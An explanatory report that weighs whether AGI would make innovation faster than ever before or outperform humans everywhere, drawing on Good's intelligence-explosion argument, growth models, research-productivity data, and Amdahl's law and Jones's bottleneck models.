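# Whether artificial general intelligence would innovate at an unprecedented rate or exceed humans in every context

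## The two claims and the premises they need

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most human mental work about as well as people do. Forecasters tend to treat two predictions about its effects as one. The rate claim is that AGI would make innovation faster than in any earlier period of history, and the superiority claim is that AGI would outperform humans in every context. Innovation means new knowledge or technology that works and that people use, so a discovery that has been published but not used is only the first part of an innovation.

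The mathematician Irving John Good made both predictions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings often drop this condition, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

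This argument depends mostly on its definition. Good supposes, without showing, that a machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity. If his reasoning holds, such a machine would lead to better machines. Faster innovation takes more steps, because a cleverer machine still has to discover something new about cells or alloys, and somebody still has to build the result and use it.

Good had already made the rate claim a few years earlier. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby and, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. Its makers would teach this last machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. At that stage Good expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note defines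 as far faster than had ever occurred in any science. Human scientists might then have to take a lesser role. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. In the later paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates have passed, which counts against his timing but does not affect his conditional argument.

An editor of the 1962 volume added two doubts below the essay. The first was that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example was psychical research. Such problems would weaken the rate claim, since they would slow science down however clever the machine was. The second doubt was that human scientists might pick up useful clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. People would then remain ahead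 in some contexts, contrary to the superiority claim.

### Either claim can be true alone

Suppose a system is as good as a competent research chemist but no better. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that digital systems can be copied without loss, including their memories, so the system's owner could run a million copies. No copy would outdo the best human chemists at anything. But if a shortage of chemists had been holding chemistry back, the field would now advance at an unprecedented rate. The rate claim would then be true of chemistry even though the superiority claim was false.

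A million competent AI chemists working together could outproduce any human laboratory, and someone might call that superiority. But they might still miss an idea that a great chemist would have had, and their output in chemistry would not make them good at treating patients or winning elections.

The reverse case is a system better than every human at every task, in a world where the important open questions need slow experiments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses such a case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He observes that particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Medicine has the same difficulty, since long-term outcome studies in humans can take decades.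 A superior system could design a better study than any human but would still have to wait just as long for the patients' outcomes. Innovation in those fields would continue at about its old speed, even though the system exceeded humans at every task.

Surveys of AI researchers treat the two claims as separate questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asks what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's own, stricter milestone for human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster global technological progress within two years of that milestone, and 80% within thirty. A separate question covered AI outperforming humans across all professions. The survey also described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent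 put the chance that this argument is broadly correct between 41% and 60%. These answers are opinions and give little evidence about mechanisms, but they show that most of the researchers were unwilling either to accept the argument or to dismiss it.

People usually make the two claims together in public statements. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that if the present trend continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. He then says that AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, and that it may be one or two years from building its next generation without human help. A reader could accept either prediction and reject the other.

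### The rate claim depends on which machine it is about

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and this report does the same from here on. They use "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. In their illustration, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

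Other definitions fall somewhere in between. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also uses "AGI", but for performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Amodei dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. It runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

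The choice of bar changes what the rate claim asserts. The median human does not do research, and a million copies of a median human would make little progress in immunology. At the lowest bar, the rate claim therefore needs the extra assumption that AGI's abilities would be uneven, as Genewein and colleagues expect. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so a system that has only just reached the median everywhere else would be far above it on many tasks. Whether innovation speeds up would then depend on whether those strengths are the ones research needs.

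Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, but he counts from the arrival of a machine that already satisfies most of the claim that AGI would exceed humans in every context. His definition therefore assumes much of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar forecast, a century of technological progress in under a decade, but their claim is bolder because they start from a weaker machine.

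For ASI, the rate claim is nearly true by definition, at least for purely mental work, because the description of ASI includes a tenfold gain in speed. How much of innovation is purely mental work remains an open question. Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they decline to promise that it could cure ageing.

### What would count as unprecedented

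The simplest reading of "an unprecedented rate" is more discoveries per year, which is also the easiest to satisfy. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent case in which an AI system generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. Such a batch sharply raises the number of theorems, whether or not the theorems are useful. Amodei's version is more careful because he weights discoveries by importance. He estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, typically a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He claims that more and better researchers could increase the rate of these major discoveries by a factor of ten or more.

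Economists would sooner look at productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. Faster growth of productivity is a sign that new knowledge has reached use. What people usually quote, though, is growth in total output, and the two can come apart. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show this with a standard model of production,

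$$Y = A\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of workers (human or artificial) and *K* is the stock of capital. They hold *A* constant, so the model contains no innovation at all, and they let the economy invest in artificial workers as it invests in machines. Output still grows by more than 30% a year, provided that an AI system able to replace one worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its income. The $15,000 is a rough figure, derived from the price of computing hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. An economy could therefore grow at a rate never seen before simply by piling up more workers of the same kind, and record growth after AGI would not by itself prove the rate claim.

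Even with that caution, output is the best long record available. Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" for a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. This is about ten times the growth typical of today's advanced economies, an increase they compare to the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution. An economy growing at 0.3% a year, roughly the pre-industrial rate if that acceleration was tenfold, doubles in about 230 years. At 3%, roughly the long-run maximum so far, it doubles in 23 years, and at 30% in a little over two and a half.

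*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output. Around 1900, birth rates in the richer countries fell, extra output stopped producing extra people, and growth levelled off. On this account, growth "faster than in any earlier period" was normal for millennia and sounds outlandish only because of the last century or so. AGI would restore this loop, since an economy can build artificial workers out of its own output. Erdil and Besiroglu find this account persuasive but concede that there is reasonable debate about the quality of the ancient data and how closely such models fit them.

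A third reading of "unprecedented" is a discontinuity, a jump in some measure of progress equal to many years of advance at the earlier rate. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 trends in the history of technology and found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, by weight, to twice its strength. The bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. On these rounded figures, explosive strength doubled twice in the thousand years and eleven more times in 1945, which is over five thousand years of progress at the old pace. Yet the group found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

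The first transatlantic telegraph cable, of 1858, is an odder example. Ships had taken more than a week to carry a message between New York and London, and the cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. At that rate, a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable broke down after roughly a month, and the next working one came eight years later. So a discontinuity can depend heavily on the measure chosen, and it need not last.

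It can also depend on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the same period, was far larger than any ship before it. Its size was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically.

Grace's figures are an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because the group mostly examined trends that people already suspected of having them. Several well-known candidates turned out to be smooth. Penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the group checked. Computer chess improved so steadily that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph, and computers overtook the best human players during that steady improvement. Machines can therefore surpass humans at a task without a discontinuity, and growth can be extremely fast without one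 if it builds up smoothly. However, of fifteen trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, fourteen had a discontinuity at the same time, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### The premises

The rate claim, on any of these readings, needs most of the following to be true.

1. AGI multiplies research effort, meaning the quantity of research labour, human or artificial, adjusted for how productive it is.
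2. Research effort is what limits progress. If slow experiments or scarce equipment set the pace, extra researchers mostly wait.
3. Where data or practical know-how is missing, AI systems can infer it from what already exists or gather it quickly.
4. The gains compound. Each advance, above all each advance in AI, makes the next one come sooner.
5. Discoveries reach use, which means that they get through trials, factories and regulators and that people actually want them.

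The superiority claim needs only two premises, and they are very strong ones.

- Capability is general, so that a system which keeps improving leaves no lasting pockets of weakness.
- More capability gives an advantage in every context, including those where chance, physical limits or other people's preferences decide the outcome.

The rate claim can be partly right. If slow experiments hold up half of biology, innovation there will speed up less than enthusiasts expect, but it may still be faster than ever before. Compounding mainly affects how long the acceleration lasts. Even if AI never improved itself, a single tenfold increase in research effort could make one decade extraordinary, but the pace would then slow because research in a field tends to get harder as the field advances. Genewein and colleagues describe AI's growing contribution and the growing difficulty of research as two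 processes "racing against each other". They add that the gap between the two rates is hard to measure in the early phase.

The superiority claim has no such give in it. The word "every" means that one lasting counterexample is enough to sink it.

Critics of Good's argument do not always distinguish the two claims. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute makes three objections in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* First, he writes that discovery is a chain with weak links, and a medical breakthrough that cannot get through clinical trials or into mass production never improves a life. Second, he argues that much of the relevant knowledge has never been put into words. Third, he argues that to be the last invention, AGI would have to outperform humans who are using AGI, which is harder than outperforming humans alone. The first two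 are serious objections to the rate claim. The third does not affect it, because if people working with AGI innovate ten times faster than people ever did before, the rate claim is true, however much the people still contribute. Frey himself expects AGI to make expertise cheaper and experimentation faster.

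## The argument from a much larger research workforce

The main argument that artificial general intelligence would innovate at an unprecedented rate is that a workforce of AI researchers would grow far faster than any human one, and that technological progress would speed up as a result. People have done nearly all of science so far, and no society can quickly add many more researchers. A new immunologist takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, and spends much of that time learning what thousands of other immunologists already know. If an AI system could do an immunologist's mental work, its owner could run another copy as soon as a computer was available.

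### What digital researchers could do that people cannot

An owner can pass on a difficult technique by copying a system that has mastered it, because the copy keeps what the original learned. A human expert has to teach each student separately, and much of their knowledge is lost when they retire.

Speed is a separate advantage. At the speeds Amodei assumes, a year of human thinking would take between four days and five weeks. That speed would help even with an argument in which each step depends on the one before, where a million extra colleagues would make little difference.

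MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several more advantages in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. An AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. It could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes, or know many sciences well enough to apply methods from one to another. Engineers could also train it primarily for research, whereas evolution shaped human brains for survival.

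Developers can also use computing power to make AI researchers better instead of more numerous. People differ only modestly in brain size and schooling, yet in some fields the best researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves for the world's side, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. The game also suggests that copying a merely competent system a million times may not produce great science.

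All of this depends on the copies being cheap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that pace, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Counting growth in hardware spending as well, they expect the world's effective computing power to rise about tenfold a year. If that lasted a decade, the world could run about 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy it can run today, which is more copies than there are people. They also note that the numbers could be smaller, because more advanced systems might each need much more computing power and owners might use the new capacity for other things.

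### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse use these advantages to forecast what they call "a century in a decade". They ask the reader to imagine the years since 1925 running ten times as fast. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first footprints on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

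They begin with people. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of the AI workforce by multiplying several trends as of March 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these had the same effect on training as increasing computing power more than tenfold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that developers use the whole gain to make models of the same ability that need less computing power to run, so that a given set of chips can run ten times as many copies each year. The stock of chips for running models was also growing 2.5-fold a year, so the AI workforce would grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5).

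They describe this as at least 600 times faster than the growth of human research, a ratio they get by dividing 2,400% annual growth by 4%. Comparing doublings per year is fairer and gives a ratio of about 80.

The figure of 25 is itself doubtful. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes in a footnote that halving the cost of running a model takes about four times the effective training power. By that rule, a tenfold improvement in training cuts the running cost only to about a third, and the workforce grows eightfold a year. This is close to the tenfold growth in computing power that Genewein and colleagues reach by a different method.

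Growth at any of these rates would barely raise total research effort at first. Suppose AI contributes a thousandth as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year. Total research effort rises by about 2% in the first year and nearly 60% in the second, then grows tenfold in the third. The turning point comes when AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this parity and think it is likely within two decades.

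They then sketch two versions of the decade after parity. In the conservative one, training runs have stopped growing because there is no more electricity for them, and other improvements have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, which makes it ten million times larger by the end. The aggressive version keeps the 25-fold rate and ends with an increase of about a hundred trillion times. It relies on AI systems speeding up AI research, the prospect behind the question that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

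### Why each advance costs more research than the last

Progress has not risen in proportion to research effort in the past, so ten million times the effort may not produce ten million times the progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but by the time of the study it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

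They found the same pattern in the United States economy as a whole. Research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by somewhat less than half, so research productivity had dropped by a factor of 41. On average it halves every 13 years, which means the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady. Research productivity also fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, for cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined. For cotton, one of their two measures rose.

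The national figures are rough. Bloom and colleagues estimate research effort by dividing spending on "intellectual property products", which include music, books and films, by the earnings of college-educated men. They also define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If researchers kept finding improvements of the same absolute size, measured research productivity would still fall. Bloom and colleagues admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

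Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, offer another explanation for part of the decline. The share of American workers who do research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people went into research first, this expansion must have brought in less able people. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. Part of their evidence is that researchers who leave for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member. Earnings are an imperfect sign of research ability, so the 49% is uncertain.

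This kind of decline stops once research's share of the workforce stops growing. Accounting for the decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. A digital workforce would not have this problem, because every copy of a system is equally able.

### What a one-off jump in research effort achieves

Economists combine these effects in one formula, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also use:

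$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, *A*. On the right, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers produce only about 32 times the growth. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

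Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the whole economy, between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn, and only 0.2 for Moore's law. The figure for Moore's law is low, even though research productivity fell faster in computer chips than in the economy at large, because chips were improving by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. Ideas about chips got only slightly harder to find with each step forward, but the industry took so many steps that it needed 18 times as many researchers.

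Suppose now that λ is 1, that β is 3 and that technology is growing by 1% a year. AGI arrives and research effort rises tenfold overnight, then stays at its new level. Growth jumps to 10% a year and at once begins to fall, since each advance makes the next one harder. With *S* constant, the growth rate *g* follows

$$\frac{1}{g(t)} = \frac{1}{g(0)} + \beta t$$

where *t* is the number of years since the jump. At the start 1/*g* is 10, and it rises by 3 each year. Growth of 5% corresponds to a value of 20, which it reaches after about 3.3 years.

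| Years after the jump | Growth per year | Technology (level at the jump = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 3.3 | 5% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 1.59 |
| 30 | 1% | 2.15 |

The first ten years of this example amount to a century of progress if the comparison is with a workforce that stays at its old size, since ten times as many researchers do in one year what that workforce would do in ten. But research workforces have been growing. If effort had instead kept growing at 3% a year, growth would have stayed at 1%, and the same advance would have taken about 46 years.

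An acceleration lasts only if research effort keeps growing. To hold growth at 10% a year in this example, effort would have to keep rising by about 30% a year after the jump. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, β is lower by a factor of 1.85, which makes it about 1.6. Growth would then take about six years to halve if effort stayed constant, and effort would still have to rise by about 16% a year to hold growth at 10%.

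### Whether the supply is large enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, values that fit the American record. On their account, 4% more research effort each year has produced productivity growth of about 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade would require ten times that growth rate for ten years. To raise growth tenfold, research effort must first jump by a factor of about 21.5. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep productivity growth at that level, which multiplies research effort by another 29 over the decade. In total, research effort must increase by a factor of about 620.

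They multiply the requirement by roughly another factor of ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and round the result to 10,000. This allowance is a guess, and the argument depends heavily on it. Their conservative scenario provides ten million, a thousand times the requirement, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

That margin is smaller if we account for the paper's footnote on running models. The conservative scenario includes a 10,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but this would reduce the compute needed to run a model only about 100-fold. Research effort would then grow by a factor of 100,000, which is still ten times the requirement.

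Amodei's forecast for biology, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, does not use a growth model. He calls it the "compressed 21st century", in a passage that the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) quotes. He argues from the history of biology's most important discoveries. A tiny number of researchers made them, often the same people repeatedly, which Amodei takes as a sign of skill rather than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realize they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small and unpromising at the start. Since most of these discoveries did not depend on one another, many researchers could have pursued them at once.

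This evidence is suggestive, but all of it comes from successes. A researcher in 1990 could not have told CRISPR apart from thousands of other bacterial oddities that have led nowhere. Repeated success may also reflect the money and students that a first success brings. Even so, the 25-year delay is hard to explain by slow experiments alone, which supports the view that more good minds would have found the technique sooner.

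### Duplicated work and copies that think alike

Nobody knows λ well. Bloom and colleagues assume 0.75 in a check on their results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt it, citing some evidence that the true value is above 0.5. If λ were 0.5, the same calculation would require about 2,900 times the research effort instead of 620 times, a figure well within the conservative scenario.

The shape of the formula matters more than the value of λ. It assumes that duplication has the same proportional effect however large the workforce becomes. American research effort grew only 23-fold in some eighty years, but the conservative scenario applies the formula to a ten-millionfold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Philip Trammell with an alternative in which researchers do the easily divided work first, leaving less and less for those who join later. Each tenfold rise in effort then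 adds the same fixed amount to growth, about 2.6 percentage points on their figures. Ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, or about thirteenfold. That is barely enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, even though the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Of the objections that accept the forecast's own framework, this is the most damaging, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that on this version the case "no longer seems clear".

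Ekerdt and Wu's finding, however, is a reason to think that λ might be closer to 1 for copies of an AI system. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that part of the apparent duplication comes from the falling ability of human recruits. Copies of an AI system would not get worse as their number grew.

But copies of one system might have the same ideas and miss the same ones. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of spotting a useful connection. The chance that at least one of 500 researchers spots it is over 99% if they think independently, but still 1% if they think exactly alike.

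Real copies would fall somewhere in between. They could read different papers and start from different hunches, and Amodei imagines groups of copies trained separately for particular tasks. Laboratories could also use systems from several developers. Copies that share more of what they learn would repeat less of one another's work, but they would also become more alike.

How much the copies' similarity matters depends on the task. If chemists want to check ten million compounds, the copies can divide the work, and it doesn't matter that they all think the same way. The similarity would do the most harm in the search for an unexpected idea, where a million copies might achieve little more than a few. Amodei's argument is about discoveries that need such ideas, so it requires researchers who are both very good and different from one another.

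### How long the growth has to last

The need to keep increasing research effort leads to an objection from the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), whom Genewein and colleagues cite when they call sustained hyperbolic growth "a strong assumption". A quantity that grows hyperbolically would become infinite at a definite date, which is impossible in a finite world. Genewein and colleagues expect some obstacle to slow growth long before then, bending the curve into an S, but they say nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

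The objection is serious for Good's intelligence explosion, which has no evident stopping point. It is weaker against the conservative version of the forecast of a century's progress in a decade, which doesn't assume hyperbolic growth. A 10,000-fold increase in research effort is a little over 13 doublings, and growth could stop permanently after that without affecting the forecast.

In the conservative scenario, training runs no longer grow, so progress relies on better algorithms and a thousandfold increase in the hardware that runs AI systems. That hardware would have to double every year for ten years, which requires chip factories and power stations as well as ideas. If it grew only tenfold and models needed only a hundredth of the computing power to run, research effort would rise by a factor of 1,000. That would meet the basic requirement of 620 but fall well short of the factor of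 10,000 needed to allow for experiments and equipment.

An unprecedented rate of innovation would require much less than a century of progress in a decade. By the same method, tripling the pace of technological progress for ten years takes about a thirteenfold increase in research effort, again before allowing for slow experiments.

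## How a few slow steps limit a whole research process

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade accounts for slow experiments and scarce equipment by requiring ten times as much research effort. This assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for a slow step. If they cannot, the step is a bottleneck, which limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow. A workforce ten million times larger might then achieve little more than one that is a thousand times larger.

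Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, then

$$\text{speed-up of the whole} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/S}$$

As *S* grows, *f*/*S* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*), which it can never exceed.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Karthik Duraisamy applies the law to science and engineering. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back commercial aviation. It could help design wings and run simulations, but manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up production lines. With *f* at 0.3, even perfect AI would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

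If an aircraft project takes ten years and AI can do three years of that work, an AI that did its share instantly would cut the project to seven years. An AI that worked ten times as fast as people would cut it to 7.3 years, so any further increase in speed would save less than four months.

The 30% is a guess, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. He notes that the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold, and that advances in one area may relieve bottlenecks in another. Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of each kind of work is fixed. When analysis gets faster, a real laboratory can do more of it or put the saved resources into experiments.

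### Research as a large number of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has a model that allows for such responses. He treats research as a large number of tasks, such as choosing a question, preparing samples and analysing data. People can do all of them and machines can do some. His "machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of better machines then depends on three quantities:

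- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do.
- *M* is how productive the machines are at those tasks, on average.
- θ (theta) describes the strength of the bottlenecks. It is negative, and the further it falls below zero, the less a plentiful supply of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another.

In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones said that "bottlenecks kill infinities". Suppose, for example, that a laboratory has two equally important tasks and works at speed 1 on one and at infinite speed on the other. If θ is 1, its overall speed is the ordinary average of the two, which is infinite. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which is only 2. As θ falls to minus infinity, the overall speed falls to 1, the speed of the slower task.

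He also used the averages to explain why high test scores can mislead. An examiner takes the ordinary average of a candidate's answers, so 98% is an excellent mark, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly at all.

Jones assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget, *D*, and divides it between people and machines in the best possible way. Its rate of progress is then

$$\text{rate of progress} = \frac{kD}{\left[\gamma\left(\dfrac{\mu}{M}\right)^{b} + (1-\gamma)\left(\dfrac{w}{H}\right)^{b}\right]^{1/b}}, \qquad b = \frac{\theta}{\theta-1}$$

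Here μ is the price of a unit of machine input, *w* is the wage and *H* is human productivity. So μ/*M* is the cost of a unit of work from a machine, and *w*/*H* is the cost of a unit from a person. The factor *k* depends on the state of the field and stays constant in the short run.

### What a little more intelligence is worth

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. Amodei proposes applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much a result improves when more intelligence goes into it and the other inputs stay the same. He compares this to an air force that has run out of planes and gets little from hiring more pilots. Planes and pilots are complementary inputs, since neither can easily replace the other.

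Jones derives a simple measure of this return. If *M* rises by 1%, the rate of progress rises by 1% multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on machines. In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending. The remaining third pays for buildings and materials as well as machines, so machines that were 1% better would speed up research by at most about 0.33%, and probably by less.

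The return on improving AI shrinks as AI gets better. Suppose AI does half the tasks and θ is −1. When AI work costs the same as human work, half the budget goes on AI, and improving it by 1% speeds up research by 0.5%. Once AI is a hundred times as cost-effective, it takes only 9% of the budget, and a further 1% improvement speeds up research by 0.09%. A laboratory at that point already has plenty of what AI provides, so it spends most of its money on the work that is still expensive.

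### The ceiling on the speed-up

Jones's equation also gives the most that AI could ever achieve while people keep some of the tasks. Start with a laboratory in which people do everything. Then γ is zero and the denominator is simply *w*/*H*. Now let AI take over a share γ of the tasks and become infinitely productive at them. The cost μ/*M* falls to zero and the first term in the brackets disappears, which leaves a denominator of (1 − γ)^(1/*b*) × *w*/*H*. Dividing the new rate of progress by the old one gives

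$$\text{maximum speed-up} = (1-\gamma)^{-1/b} = (1-\gamma)^{-(1-1/\theta)}$$

The table compares this ceiling with the speed-up under a less extreme assumption, that AI is a hundred times as cost-effective as people.

| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling with perfect bottlenecks (θ = −∞) | Ceiling with θ = −1 | AI 100 times as cost-effective as people, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
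| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 84 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | 100 |

With perfect bottlenecks, the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. If AI does half the work for free, the laboratory can spend twice as much on the other half, so research goes twice as fast. With θ at −1, research goes four times as fast, because abundant AI work can partly replace human work. For example, unlimited analysis might get more out of each experiment.

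The ceiling disappears if AI does every task, because no expensive human work is left to slow the process down. Progress then rises in proportion to the AI's productivity. How much the last 1% of tasks matters depends on how productive the AI is. With infinitely productive AI, automating those tasks turns a finite speed-up into an infinite one, but with AI that is a hundred times as cost-effective as people, it only raises the speed-up from 84-fold to 100-fold.

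Jones gives a more general formula for infinite *M*. He multiplies the share of human tasks that people keep by labour's share of the original budget, and raises the product to the power −1/*b*. In a laboratory that starts with no machines, labour's share is 1 and people keep 1 − γ of the tasks, so his formula gives the same ceiling.

His own examples start from a laboratory that already spends a third of its budget on machines. With θ at −1, if AI takes over 90% of the tasks that people now do and all machines become infinitely productive, research goes 225 times as fast. This is 2.25 times the 100 in the table because the existing machines become infinitely productive too.

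But a more capable AI system would not make laboratory equipment, such as a centrifuge, infinitely productive. If the existing equipment got no better, the same equation would give a speed-up of 6.25 instead of 225. Even if AI did every task that people now do, at no cost, research would go only nine times as fast. The laboratory could spend three times as much on equipment, and having everything else in abundance would triple the speed again. Non-labour spending is a third of research spending on average across many fields, so the limit would be much higher in a field that needs little equipment, but 225 is far too high for a typical laboratory.

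Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast in some field. In his example, this requires AI to take over at least about half of the tasks people now do, however clever it is. If AI does 60% of the tasks, the machines must also become roughly 100 times as productive, and if it does 80%, roughly 10 times. He concludes that Amodei's millions of artificial geniuses would fall short of transformative AI in any field where more than half of the human tasks can't be done on a computer.

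These results are a serious problem for the forecast of a century of progress in a decade, which needs a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. They matter less for the weaker claim that AGI would make innovation faster than ever. In a field already advancing at a record pace, a 1.4-fold speed-up would set a new record. Aviation is not advancing at a record pace. Jones remarks in his talk that transport went from the horse to the jet plane and that people have hardly travelled any faster since.

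The model can overstate the benefit of AI because it measures everything in money. A laboratory with free AI can spend what it saves on its slowest step, and in the equation this always helps. But if the step is slow because cells take time to grow, extra money may only pay for running more experiments at once. The model can also understate the benefit because it holds the budget constant, and governments and companies might well spend more on research if each dollar achieved more.

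### How strong the bottlenecks are

The sign of θ determines whether progress has a ceiling. If θ were zero or positive, infinite productivity at some tasks would make progress infinite even if the rest stayed slow. Jones's main evidence that θ is negative comes from his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how research teams' results varied with their members in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one.

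The study measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. Abundant analysis might make up for scarce experiments to a greater or lesser degree, and Jones has no direct estimate of this.

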